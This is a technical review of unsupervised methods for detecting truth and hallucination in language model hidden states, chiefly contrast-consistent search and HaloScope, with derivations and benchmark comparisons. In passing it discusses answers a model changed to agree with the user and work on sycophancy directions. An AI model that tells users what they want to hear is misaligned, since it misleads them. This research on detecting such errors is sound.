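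v₁ = argmax over unit vectors v of Σᵢ ⟨φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻), v⟩².

In the four-question example, the squared differences add up to 16 along the truth axis and 0 along the topic axis, so v₁ is the truth direction. If a model answered "yes" to all four questions and HaloScope received only those answers, centering would give the same four vectors as the "Yes, normalized" column. Their squared positions add up to 36 along the topic axis and 4 along the truth axis, so HaloScope would choose the topic axis and give all four answers a score of 9.

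The cancellation is easy to see in general. Write the two normalized embeddings as

φ̃(x⁺) = t + (y/2)δ and φ̃(x⁻) = t − (y/2)δ,

where t is everything the two versions share, δ is the vector from the average false version to the average true one, and y is 1 if "yes" is right and −1 if it is wrong. Subtracting leaves yδ, and t disappears however much it varies between questions. HaloScope can't do this because it has no second version of the answer. It can subtract only the average over all questions, which leaves each question's own topic in place.

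In the previous section's running example, the truth direction had less variance than a topic direction with a variance of 6, although the two groups were 4 apart. Suppose the true and false versions of a statement are also 4 apart, each version has independent noise with a variance of 1, and each answer is right half the time. The differences then have a variance of 16 + 2 = 18 along the truth direction and 0 along the topic direction, because both versions share the same topic. Even if the topic variation were independent between the two versions, subtracting would only double its variance to 12. Subtracting quadruples the variance due to truth but only doubles the variance of anything independent between the versions.

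The hallucination rate also doesn't matter, because every pair contains exactly one true statement and one false one. The relevant balance is how often "yes" is the correct answer, and whoever constructs the data can often adjust that.

Differencing can't remove other features that distinguish the two versions, such as which answer sounds more familiar. Separate normalization removes only the average effect of the final word, and researchers have built cases in which CCS finds one of these other features instead of truth. The texts also have to be paired by question. The reading vector of Zou and colleagues is likewise the top principal component of differences, but when they pair texts at random, the topics don't cancel.

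Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that CCS itself depends on the same subtraction. It answers "yes" when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻), and because the sigmoid always increases, this happens exactly when

θᵀ(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0.

So the topic affects training but not the final decision. With θ = (1, 1), the probe in the example gets all four questions right, but its loss on the cat pair is 0.74 because the topic pushes both probabilities toward 0. The CCS loss is therefore lower for directions where the two versions are far apart and their midpoints vary little between questions.

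That extra preference doesn't clearly help. Fry and colleagues tested both methods on five data sets, using hidden states from three models, one of them read in two places. The top principal component of the differences averaged 73.1% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.1%, with the principal component doing better on three of the four sets of hidden states. Random directions averaged 63.9%, again with the better sign chosen afterwards. On 400 balanced questions, choosing the sign this way would raise a useless direction from 50% to only about 52%, so truth seems to account for much of what remains after subtraction. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of its paired data and that the exact loss isn't essential.

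### What each method needs and assumes

| | CCS | Top component of differences | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Both versions of each statement | Both versions of each statement | One generated answer per question |
| Assumption about truth | A statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | Truth is the main difference between the versions | False answers are a minority, far out along high-variance directions |
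| Removed before fitting | The yes average and the no average | Those averages and everything the pair shares | The average of all answers |
| Sign | Open; needs a few labels or the "and" test | Open; needs a few labels or the "and" test | Squaring, which treats distant answers as false |
| Free-form answers | Need an opposite | Need an opposite | Work directly |

CCS often did well with a small number of pairs, so neither approach seems to need much unlabeled data.

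HaloScope needs labels to choose its layer and other settings. CCS can compare candidate probes by their loss, which requires no labels. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, trained the probe ten times from different starting points, and kept the run with the lowest loss. HaloScope has no similar way to compare candidates without labels, because a large singular value shows only that the answers vary.

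A low loss isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. One of the models, UnifiedQA, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Burns and colleagues used the encoder's hidden states because these generally gave a lower loss, but in Fry and colleagues' tests, CCS averaged 69% accuracy on the encoder and 83% on the decoder. On one set of yes-no questions, the probe's outputs looked far more confident on the encoder, where it was right 52% of the time, than on the decoder, where it was right 98% of the time. Fry and colleagues recommend against interpreting the outputs as probabilities.

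Both methods also need hidden states that separate true from false well enough for a supervised probe to succeed, and no choice of loss or scaling removes this requirement. Burns and colleagues add that the model must be actively evaluating whether its input is true, and they say it isn't clear when that happens.

### What is the opposite of a free-form answer?

If a model generates the claim that Python came out in 1985, there is no obvious x⁻. One option is to turn the answer into a yes-no question, such as "Is 1985 the correct answer?", and add "Yes" or "No". This gives a proper negation, and the topic cancels. However, the model must then process two more texts, and the resulting hidden states reflect its assessment of the answer after generating it.

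Another option is to pair the answer with a different answer. But the loss is designed for pairs in which exactly one answer is true, and 1985 and 1987 are both wrong. A perfect probe would give both a probability of 0, and its loss would be 1, four times the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.5. Normalizing the two sets separately also becomes less useful, since they no longer differ by one fixed word.

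The three papers that compare CCS with HaloScope handled this differently:

- Du and colleagues tested one version of CCS trained on human-written answers and another trained on the same model generations as HaloScope. Their paper doesn't explain how they formed pairs in either case. HaloScope's data has only one generation per question, so the opposites for the second version must have come from somewhere else.
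- Li and colleagues used the original loss, with ten restarts and the lowest loss deciding between them. They used labels only to choose the sign. Their description refers to "positive" and "negative" embeddings without specifying the texts behind them.
- Zhang and colleagues changed the method more. Their "CCS" is a linear classifier trained on difference vectors with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss that requires a target label for each example. They also measured its AUROC on "symmetric test-time difference pairs" instead of single answers.

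The last change could make the test easier. If each difference is between a truthful answer and a hallucinated one, and the test includes both a − b and b − a, the detector can compare two answers directly to decide which is false. If the scores of single answers are normally distributed with means δ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2) on single answers and Φ(δ) on symmetric differences. A reported 66.85 would then correspond to about 62 on single answers. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this correction applies.

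### The head-to-head results

In the 2024 experiments, HaloScope won every comparison with CCS by a wide margin.

| Benchmark | CCS, human-written answers | CCS, model generations | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7b | 61.27 | 67.95 | 78.64 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-7b | 60.73 | 63.61 | 77.40 |
| CoQA, Llama-2-7b | 50.22 | 51.32 | 76.42 |
| TyDiQA-GP, Llama-2-7b | 75.49 | 80.38 | 94.04 |
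| TruthfulQA, OPT-6.7b | 60.27 | 63.91 | 73.17 |
| TriviaQA, OPT-6.7b | 51.11 | 53.89 | 72.36 |
| CoQA, OPT-6.7b | 53.09 | 57.95 | 77.64 |
| TyDiQA-GP, OPT-6.7b | 65.73 | 64.62 | 80.98 |

On question answering, HaloScope leads the version of contrast-consistent search trained on generations by at least 9 points. With ROUGE-L labels, its lead on TruthfulQA is 14 points. The gap is smaller outside question answering, at 2.6 points on machine-written articles and 4.5 on summaries.

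HaloScope's lead over CCS doesn't come from its second-stage classifier. When Du and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on pseudo-labels made from CCS scores, its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 69.13, barely above the 67.95 for CCS alone. Its AUROC on TyDiQA-GP was 82.83. But they ran CCS with its default settings, and the resulting detector was close to chance on CoQA. That might reflect how they built the contrast pairs as much as any weakness in the idea behind CCS.

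The 2026 results look quite different. Zhang and colleagues tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, using school math problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH-500.

| Benchmark | CCS, Qwen3-8B | HaloScope, Qwen3-8B | CCS, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | HaloScope, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 66.85 | 57.78 | 59.62 | 58.10 |
| TriviaQA | 59.24 | 55.73 | 63.99 | 56.61 |
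| GSM8K | 57.98 | 66.24 | 53.30 | 55.16 |
| MATH-500 | 55.64 | 59.81 | 54.44 | 63.77 |

For both models, CCS does better on both sets of factual questions, and HaloScope does better on both sets of math problems. Some of the gaps are small, and the MATH-500 test set has only 125 answers, so scores near chance have a standard error of at least about 5 points. These results are too uncertain to conclude that negation suits facts and variance suits math.

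The other 2026 comparison doesn't support that pattern. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, but CCS led HaloScope by 13 points (69.91 to 56.89), whereas HaloScope led by 8 points in Zhang and colleagues' test. On TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues found a 9-point lead for CCS, while Li and colleagues found a near tie, 60.45 to 60.96. The papers use different prompts, labels, embeddings and versions of both methods, and these choices evidently matter more than the subject of the questions.

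Averaged over Li and colleagues' eight question-answering data sets, the results depend on the model:

| Model | CCS | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.51 | 60.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.82 | 60.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.24 | 59.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.70 | 56.64 |

On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which they tested on seven data sets including two of programming problems, HaloScope led on five.

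The averages are less reliable than they appear. HaloScope has the same AUROC, to two decimals, for the two smaller Llama models on nine of the benchmark's 17 data sets. Two different models would almost never match that often, so some of the numbers were probably copied, which would make at least one of the two Llama comparisons unreliable.

The Qwen3-8B average depends heavily on HotpotQA, where CCS scored 82.81 and HaloScope 59.38. Without HotpotQA, HaloScope's lead on Qwen3-8B grows from 1 point to 4.5. Every detector's AUROC for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA is a multiple of 1/128, as would happen with only 64 pairs of a false and a true answer (from eight of each, for example) if ties count as half.

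HaloScope also benefited more from labels than CCS did in this benchmark, yet it still scored lower on Qwen3-14B. Neither method has an AUROC below 50 in the full results, though many are only just above it. The benchmark probably reverses scores that are below chance, in which case a useless detector would average somewhat more than 50. The CCS averages on the Llama models may therefore contain very little signal.

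HaloScope was clearly better in the experiments that introduced it, but neither method has been consistently better since. These comparisons don't test the main theoretical advantage of CCS, because they don't establish that subtracting the paired embeddings canceled out the topic. A direct test would use one set of generated answers and make two versions of each, one with "This answer is correct" added and one with "This answer is incorrect" added. It would then compute the leading direction twice, once from the original answers' embeddings and once from the differences between the two versions' embeddings. If both used the same layer and the same few labels to choose the sign, any gap in AUROC would come from the pairing.

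## What do unsupervised directions pick up in practice?

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested the theory that subtracting paired statements makes truth easier to find. When they added irrelevant text to the prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods often learned to detect that text instead of the right answer.

### Can other features satisfy the CCS loss?

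The CCS loss is low when a probe's probabilities are consistent and confident, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can meet both conditions using any feature of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the yes version and 0 for the no version of every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for every other question. Each pair of outputs adds up to 1 and includes a 0, so the loss is zero, but the answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

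A further theorem covers less confident probes. If a probe gives the two versions of a question 0.9 and 0.2, changing these to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term does change, because it rewards only outputs near 0, so the proof uses a symmetric version that treats outputs near 1 the same way. With this version, reversing the answers to any selection of questions in this way doesn't change the loss.

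The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A linear probe can't compute every feature from a hidden state, but one with 4,096 weights can usually fit any mix of yes and no answers on up to about 2,000 training pairs, so this restriction gives limited protection. Which probe training finds therefore depends on which features are prominent in the hidden states, and this has to be determined by experiment.

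### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested three methods: CCS, taking the top principal component of the differences, and using k-means to sort the differences into two clusters. They used three language models and 50 random seeds per method. In the main task, each prompt contains a movie review and a statement that its sentiment is positive or negative.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested three methods, CCS, k-means and the top principal component, on classifying movie reviews as positive or negative using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. All three did well on the original prompts. Adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompt pairs and "Shed" to the rest lowered their accuracy on the reviews to 50%, which is chance. The top component and k-means now mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed", and many of the CCS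 runs did so with 100% accuracy.

This is surprising, because both versions of a pair end in the same word, so subtraction should cancel its effect. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how the effect can remain. A hidden state may depend on the combination of two words as well as on each word separately. Suppose the positive and negative versions are 6 units apart along some direction when they end in "Banana" and 2 units apart when they end in "Shed". The average gap is 4, so normalization leaves +2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair. If the gap due to truth is smaller than that, the random word determines the leading direction.

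In the next experiment, the prompt describes Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and states her opinion of the review, which is again chosen at random. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. In each pair, exactly one version agrees with Alice and exactly one is true, so the structure of the pairs doesn't favor truth over agreement with her. Farquhar and colleagues add that the methods may be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than tracking an opinion.

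Subtler distractions had less effect. In one test, Alice never comments on the text in question, but earlier examples show her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers, while the other two methods mostly gave the right ones. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also less affected by distractions, so Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result. A supervised probe worked well throughout, so the hidden states still contained the right answer.

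Changing the prompt can also affect accuracy without an added distractor. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with Chinchilla was poor when the prompt only asked whether an answer was true. It improved when the prompt included instructions to read questions literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the prompt attributed those instructions to a "Professor Smith". There is no principled way to choose among these prompts without labels.

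### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose a repair called Cluster-Norm. It averages the two embeddings in each pair, clusters the averages, and then normalizes the yes and no versions separately within each cluster. In the example above, the "Banana" pairs form one cluster with a gap of 6 and the "Shed" pairs form another with a gap of 2. Subtracting each cluster's own gap leaves nothing for the probe to detect. Truth should survive because each pair has one true and one false version, so their effects cancel in the average and don't influence the clustering.

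The table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B. The last three rows use a set of true and false claims.

| Experiment | Supervised probe | Top component | Top component with Cluster-Norm | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 94 | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 |
| Alice's opinion | 85 | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 |
| Plain prompt | 81 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 |
| Literal instructions | 81 | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
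| Professor Smith | 81 | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 |

Cluster-Norm recovers most of the accuracy lost to random words but is still much less accurate than the supervised probe. It doesn't reduce the effect of prompt wording. The supervised probe is equally accurate with all three prompts, so the instructions seem to make the right answer more prominent rather than add information about it. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method can't distinguish the model's own knowledge from the knowledge of a character it is simulating.

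They also found that distractions had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues reported. Few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, but accuracy on the reviews was only 56%, so many probes had presumably learned neither her opinion nor the correct labels. The experiment with Alice's dislike of companies didn't replicate on any of the three models they tried.

The method's main assumption is that a pair's average embedding carries no information about the right answer. This is questionable for movie reviews, because both versions contain the review and its sentiment is the right answer. If a cluster contained only positive reviews, "positive" would always be correct there, and normalization would remove the truth signal too. The results suggest this wasn't a big problem here. HaloScope can't use the repair as it stands because it has no pairs to average. Clustering single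 answers instead might group the false ones together and remove the difference between true and false answers that HaloScope relies on.

### When truth is the most prominent feature

In other experiments, the leading directions have captured truth even without pairs. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) computed principal components for sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with one template and one topic per set. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, the top two components clearly separated true statements from false ones.

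Uniform statements satisfy the variance condition almost by design because they share a topic and format and are about the same length, so little besides their truth varies. The embedding also comes from the final period, which is the same token every time. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, for example putting those ending in "China" together whether or not they were true. On comparisons of numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model grouped statements by surface features such as the word "eighty". Du and colleagues used a model of that size for most of their tests.

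The sets are also balanced, which makes the direction easiest to find but can make HaloScope's squared score no better than chance. The results therefore support the idea that SVD can find a truth direction, but they don't support HaloScope's method of scoring answers with it.

### A direction that reverses under negation

Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could be perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate a statement's hidden state as

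(topic average) + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both cases, while t_P reverses when the statement contains "not".

Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is

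‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

If t_P is longer than t_G, a probe trained on affirmative statements classifies negated ones backwards. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports both cases in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%, and probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12 the two shares were about equal, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. The paper concludes that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition between layers, not a universal property of truth directions.

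Pairing a statement with its negation removes t_P. If the affirmative version is true, its embedding contains t_G + t_P and the negated version's contains −t_G + t_P, so the difference is 2t_G. Without such pairs, SVD on a mixture of affirmative and negated answers could return t_P, which can't be used to tell whether an answer is true without also knowing whether it contains a negation.

Bürger and colleagues report that the first two principal components capture more than 60% of the truth-related variance and roughly match t_G and t_P. Before computing the components, they subtract each topic's average activation, then use labels to average the true and false statements separately within each topic. These steps remove the variation that competes with truth in HaloScope's data, so the result isn't evidence that SVD would find the same directions without labels.

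### Why free-form answers are harder

Generated answers are much less uniform than curated statements. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) plotted the hidden states of models' own answers to seven sets of questions. The answers clustered mostly by task and only secondarily by whether they were right. HaloScope usually runs on one benchmark at a time, which avoids the large differences between tasks, but a chatbot's traffic would mix many tasks.

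Topic can also predict errors. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), hallucination rates ranged from 0% for some topics to 60% for math problems, with 14% for casual conversation.

Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of math answers and casual replies, with the hallucination rates from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. A detector that only recognized the topic would have an AUROC of 0.74, without any information about whether a particular answer is true.

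Length affects the score more directly. Bürger and colleagues found that squared positions along t_G shrink as statements get longer, and compensated by multiplying each position by the square root of the token count. If that correction is about right, a 10-token answer would have four times the squared score of an equally truthful 40-token answer.

*HD-NDEs* (2025) is a partial counterexample. The top two components separated true from false answers fairly clearly on TruthfulQA, but not on a set of simple factual statements. The paper attributes this difference to its TruthfulQA answers, which were selected to differ greatly in wording. The components may therefore have separated answers by wording that correlated with truth.

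### Do truth directions carry over to new questions?

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on each of their seven question sets. The probes transferred among sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and math or biology. Probes trained on six sets also performed substantially worse when tested on the seventh.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. With Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. A probe trained on all their data sets together worked well on each of them. They argue that truth directions range from general to specific, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove there is no general direction.

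They also criticize the usual practice of comparing directions by the angle between them. Their data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so the ordinary angle between two probes depends heavily on dimensions in which the data barely varies. An angle weighted by the data's variance predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary angle). This weakens the argument that nearly perpendicular truth directions must be unrelated, but it doesn't explain the drops in AUROC that Azizian and colleagues measured.

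A joint probe that works everywhere may not reflect a single shared direction. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one jointly. Labels make it possible to build such a sum, but nothing in SVD would lead it to combine the right directions.

Transfer also depends on the prompt and on how difficult the question is. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a country. Its AUROC on lists of five cities was 0.57, while a probe trained on those longer lists reached 0.82. For simple facts, asking the model whether the statement was correct produced a probe direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and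 colleagues' summary, it found that probes transfer well across simple logical changes but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

### Truth, belief or confidence?

A direction that predicts errors might track whether an answer is true, whether the model internally represents it as true (its "belief"), or how confident or typical the answer is. These properties are usually correlated, but they differ for some answers.

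| Answer | True? | Believed? | Confident or typical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A misconception learned from the training text | No | Yes | Yes |
| A correct guess about an obscure subject | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| A wrong answer given to agree with the user | No | No | Perhaps |
| "The city of Paris is not in France" | No | No | Yes |

Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which explains the seemingly odd last row. Marks and Tegmark used such cases to test whether their directions merely tracked probable text. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on data sets where the false statements were more probable, so the truth probes must have used something else. However, Marks and Tegmark couldn't separate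 truth from what people commonly believe, because their statements were all uncontroversial.

Misconceptions are especially hard for hallucination detectors to catch. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that detectors were significantly worse at catching false answers based on associations the model had learned than at catching other false answers. The paper argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. HaloScope does well on TruthfulQA, which is full of misconceptions, but it may not be tracking truth. Many correct answers on TruthfulQA deny the question's premise, so a direction that tracked denial could also do well.

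Ying and colleagues tried to separate truth from what the user expects by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements as lies in this setting because the user expected false ones. On this data, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so they didn't track either one cleanly. They also scored near chance on answers that the model had changed to agree with the user. Probes transferred better to those answers before chat training, with an AUROC of 0.74 for the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 for the chat version.

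Scores based on the geometry of hidden states can also respond to other flaws. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.92 for severe errors in math, but also 0.83 for answers that were only incomplete. Such a detector could still be useful, but a high score wouldn't necessarily mean the answer was false.

### What do HaloScope's own directions encode?

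No published work seems to inspect HaloScope's top singular vectors directly. The experiments in Du's dissertation test how well the score works, but they don't examine what the directions represent.

The closest evidence comes from *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), which removed principal components from the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Removing the top component at layer 12 mainly made the model skip its introductory phrases and answer directly. HaloScope worked best around the same depth in a similar model, so its leading direction might also reflect response format, although short answers to trivia questions leave less room for format to vary.

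*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) offers some indirect support for HaloScope. On TyDiQA-GP, hallucinated answers from a Qwen model had a higher effective rank than correct ones, which fits the idea that there are many ways to be wrong. But a higher effective rank doesn't mean more variance overall, so this result doesn't show that false answers lie farther out along the top few directions.

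A direct test would be easy to run on any labeled benchmark. One would compute the top ten singular vectors as usual, record each answer's position along each of them, and correlate the positions and their squares with correctness, length and whether the answer is a refusal. Topic has no numerical order, so one would instead measure the share of variance in the positions and their squares that lies between topics. With 512 answers, this gives 80 comparisons, and a correlation needs to exceed about 0.09 to stand out from noise. About four would do so by chance, so the strongest results would need checking on fresh answers.

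A correlation with correctness wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose the squared position correlates 0.3 with being false, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 if half the answers are false. Suppose also that length correlates 0.6 with the squared position and 0.5 with being false. The correlation that remains after accounting for length is

(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0,

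so the direction would add nothing to a simple count of tokens.

One could also check which words a direction favors by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's hidden states into word predictions. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) did this for ten principal components related to sycophancy. One end favored words like "reasoning" and "rationale", while the other favored a mix of agreement words and unrelated programming terms. If HaloScope's leading direction favored phrases of hesitation or refusal, that would suggest it tracks confidence. A more direct test for truth would be to measure AUROC within groups of answers of similar length on the same topic, excluding refusals.

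## Do the results hold on newer models and shared benchmarks?

Four papers from 2026 test HaloScope on models newer than the ones Du and colleagues used. In three of them, HaloScope does only slightly better than chance on most question answering, even where supervised probes do well. In the fourth, its average AUROC is 0.82, but the labels are based on whether a model contradicts itself, not on whether it is right.

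### A shared benchmark of 17 data sets

Li and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier papers had used different models, prompts and labels, any of which could make one detector look better than another. A model answers each question once, and the software stores that answer along with five sampled alternatives, the token probabilities and the hidden states. All 16 detectors use the same stored data and labels. Eight of the 17 data sets test question answering, and the others include summaries, math, programming and tool use. They split each data set into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

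The table gives average AUROCs on the question-answering sets. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's supervised classifier from 2023.

| Model | HaloScope | SAPLMA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.57 | 81.03 | 75.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.89 | 76.04 | 71.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.23 | 80.88 | 66.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.64 | 73.98 | 67.20 |

Across all 17 data sets and four models, HaloScope beats SAPLMA in two of 68 comparisons. It also loses on all four averages to perplexity, which needs no training or hidden states. Two of HaloScope's three authors coauthored the benchmark, so this is not a hostile outside test. The benchmark's version of HaloScope also had more help from labels than the original.

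Three of the data sets also appear in the 2024 experiments. The next table uses the Qwen models because of the suspected copying error in the results for the two smaller Llama models.

| Benchmark | HaloScope, Llama-2-7b (2024) | HaloScope, Qwen3-8B | HaloScope, Qwen3-14B | SAPLMA, Qwen3-8B | SAPLMA, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.64 | 60.96 | 56.08 | 85.71 | 75.09 |
| TriviaQA | 77.40 | 59.42 | 54.01 | 85.41 | 86.55 |
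| CoQA | 76.42 | 51.00 | 58.74 | 70.63 | 73.01 |

HaloScope's scores are 18 to 25 points lower than in 2024. They may still be slightly too high, because the benchmark reverses any score below chance on the test set. With this reversal, an uninformative detector would average about 54 on a test set of about 150 answers, roughly the size of the TruthfulQA test set, and HaloScope's 56.08 is only about 2 points higher.

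A bigger model doesn't help HaloScope much. On Llama-3.3-70B, it scores 54.38 on TruthfulQA and 57.02 on TriviaQA, compared with 81.13 and 87.08 for SAPLMA. HaloScope beats SAPLMA on one of the seven data sets tested with that model, which consists of multiple-choice science questions (70.43 to 68.20).

HaloScope is still fast. When Li and colleagues timed the detectors on up to 100 examples per data set, HaloScope took 4.8 seconds, while most methods that sample extra answers took over 430. In these small runs, HaloScope also had a higher average AUROC than SAPLMA, 68.5 to 58.3. SAPLMA trained on only about 60 labeled answers, so pseudo-labels might be most useful when labels are scarce. But each test set had only about 20 answers, and the gap is roughly one standard error.

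### A rerun by HaloScope's first author

Zhang and colleagues used HaloScope as a baseline for their own method. They took the embedding from the last token of the final answer, after the model's written reasoning, and split the data as in the 2024 paper. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer was correct, and answers it marked "not attempted" counted as hallucinations.

On Qwen3-8B with unmodified embeddings, HaloScope scored 57.78 on TruthfulQA and 55.73 on TriviaQA, while a supervised probe scored 78.66 and 86.64. These gaps of 21 and 31 points are larger than the 2.4-point gap Du and colleagues found on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7b. The gaps on math are smaller, at 12 points for GSM8K and 7 for MATH-500.

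This is the most worrying result for the method. The implementation is closer to the original than the benchmark's version, and HaloScope's first author is a coauthor. Both detectors have one hidden layer of 512 units. Their training differs in a few details, but most of the gap probably comes from replacing real labels with pseudo-labels.

Some of the baselines don't seem to have trained properly, though. On TriviaQA with the distilled DeepSeek model, the supervised probe scored 48.83, below chance, while another method that trains on some labels reached 85.73. The information was clearly there, so the probe should have scored higher.

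On a second random split of TruthfulQA, HaloScope's AUROC on Qwen3-8B was 34.17, about four standard errors below chance. Reversing the score would have given 65.83, and the procedure should have done this, because it chooses the sign with validation labels. If the validation set has 50 answers of each kind, a score with a true AUROC of 66 would get the wrong sign less than once in 100 tries. An error in that run therefore seems more likely than bad luck. Even with the sign corrected, the two splits differ by 8 points, so HaloScope's score on this benchmark is quite uncertain.

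### Testing on answers the model didn't write

*PARALLAX* compares 22 detectors on six collections of answers, but tests HaloScope only on Llama-3.3-70B. In four of the collections, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one, so the detectors are tested on how the model processes supplied text rather than on how it behaves when it makes its own mistakes.

The paper includes a control that compares the text of the answers, without using the model's internal states, to show how much can be detected from the wording alone.

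| Collection | Answers | HaloScope | SAPLMA | Text control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Supplied in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| MedHallu | Supplied in the prompt | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Supplied in the prompt | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Legal | Supplied in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth | Freely generated | 0.51 | 0.46 | – |
| HaluBench | Freely generated | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

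The paper's text calls HaloScope's HaluBench result near chance and gives a range of 0.49 to 0.62 for a group of detectors that includes HaloScope, but the results table lists 0.67. HaluBench has 500 answers, half of them false. Even if the test used only the 100 held-out answers, 0.67 would be about three standard errors above chance, so "near chance" is wrong if the table is right. However, the text control scored higher, so HaloScope may have detected differences in wording.

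The freely generated answers are probably not Llama-3.3-70B's own either. RAGTruth and HaluBench were both published in 2024, before that model came out in December, so their labels must describe answers from other models. That makes all six collections a poor match for a method designed to learn from a model's own output. The RAGTruth result is also weak evidence about HaloScope in particular, since SAPLMA failed there too.

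Another problem is that exactly half of the answers in HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and HaluBench are false. At that hallucination rate, the squared score can be no better than chance even if SVD finds a perfect truth direction, so the original HaloScope could fail on these four collections too.

### High scores against a different target

The best results for HaloScope since 2024 come from Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*. They study long responses, which they divide into separate claims, about 15 per response. To label the claims, they sample 20 more responses to the same prompt and have a judge model decide whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is

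contradictions / (contradictions + supports).

If 12 samples contradict a claim, 4 support it and 4 don't mention it, the label is 12/16, or 0.75. For the AUROC, labels of 0.5 or more count as positive.

HaloScope gives each response a single score, which applies to every claim in it. Its AUROC averages 0.820 over five models, ranging from 0.776 on Mistral-7B to 0.835 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A supervised network that is given the start and end of each claim averages 0.879.

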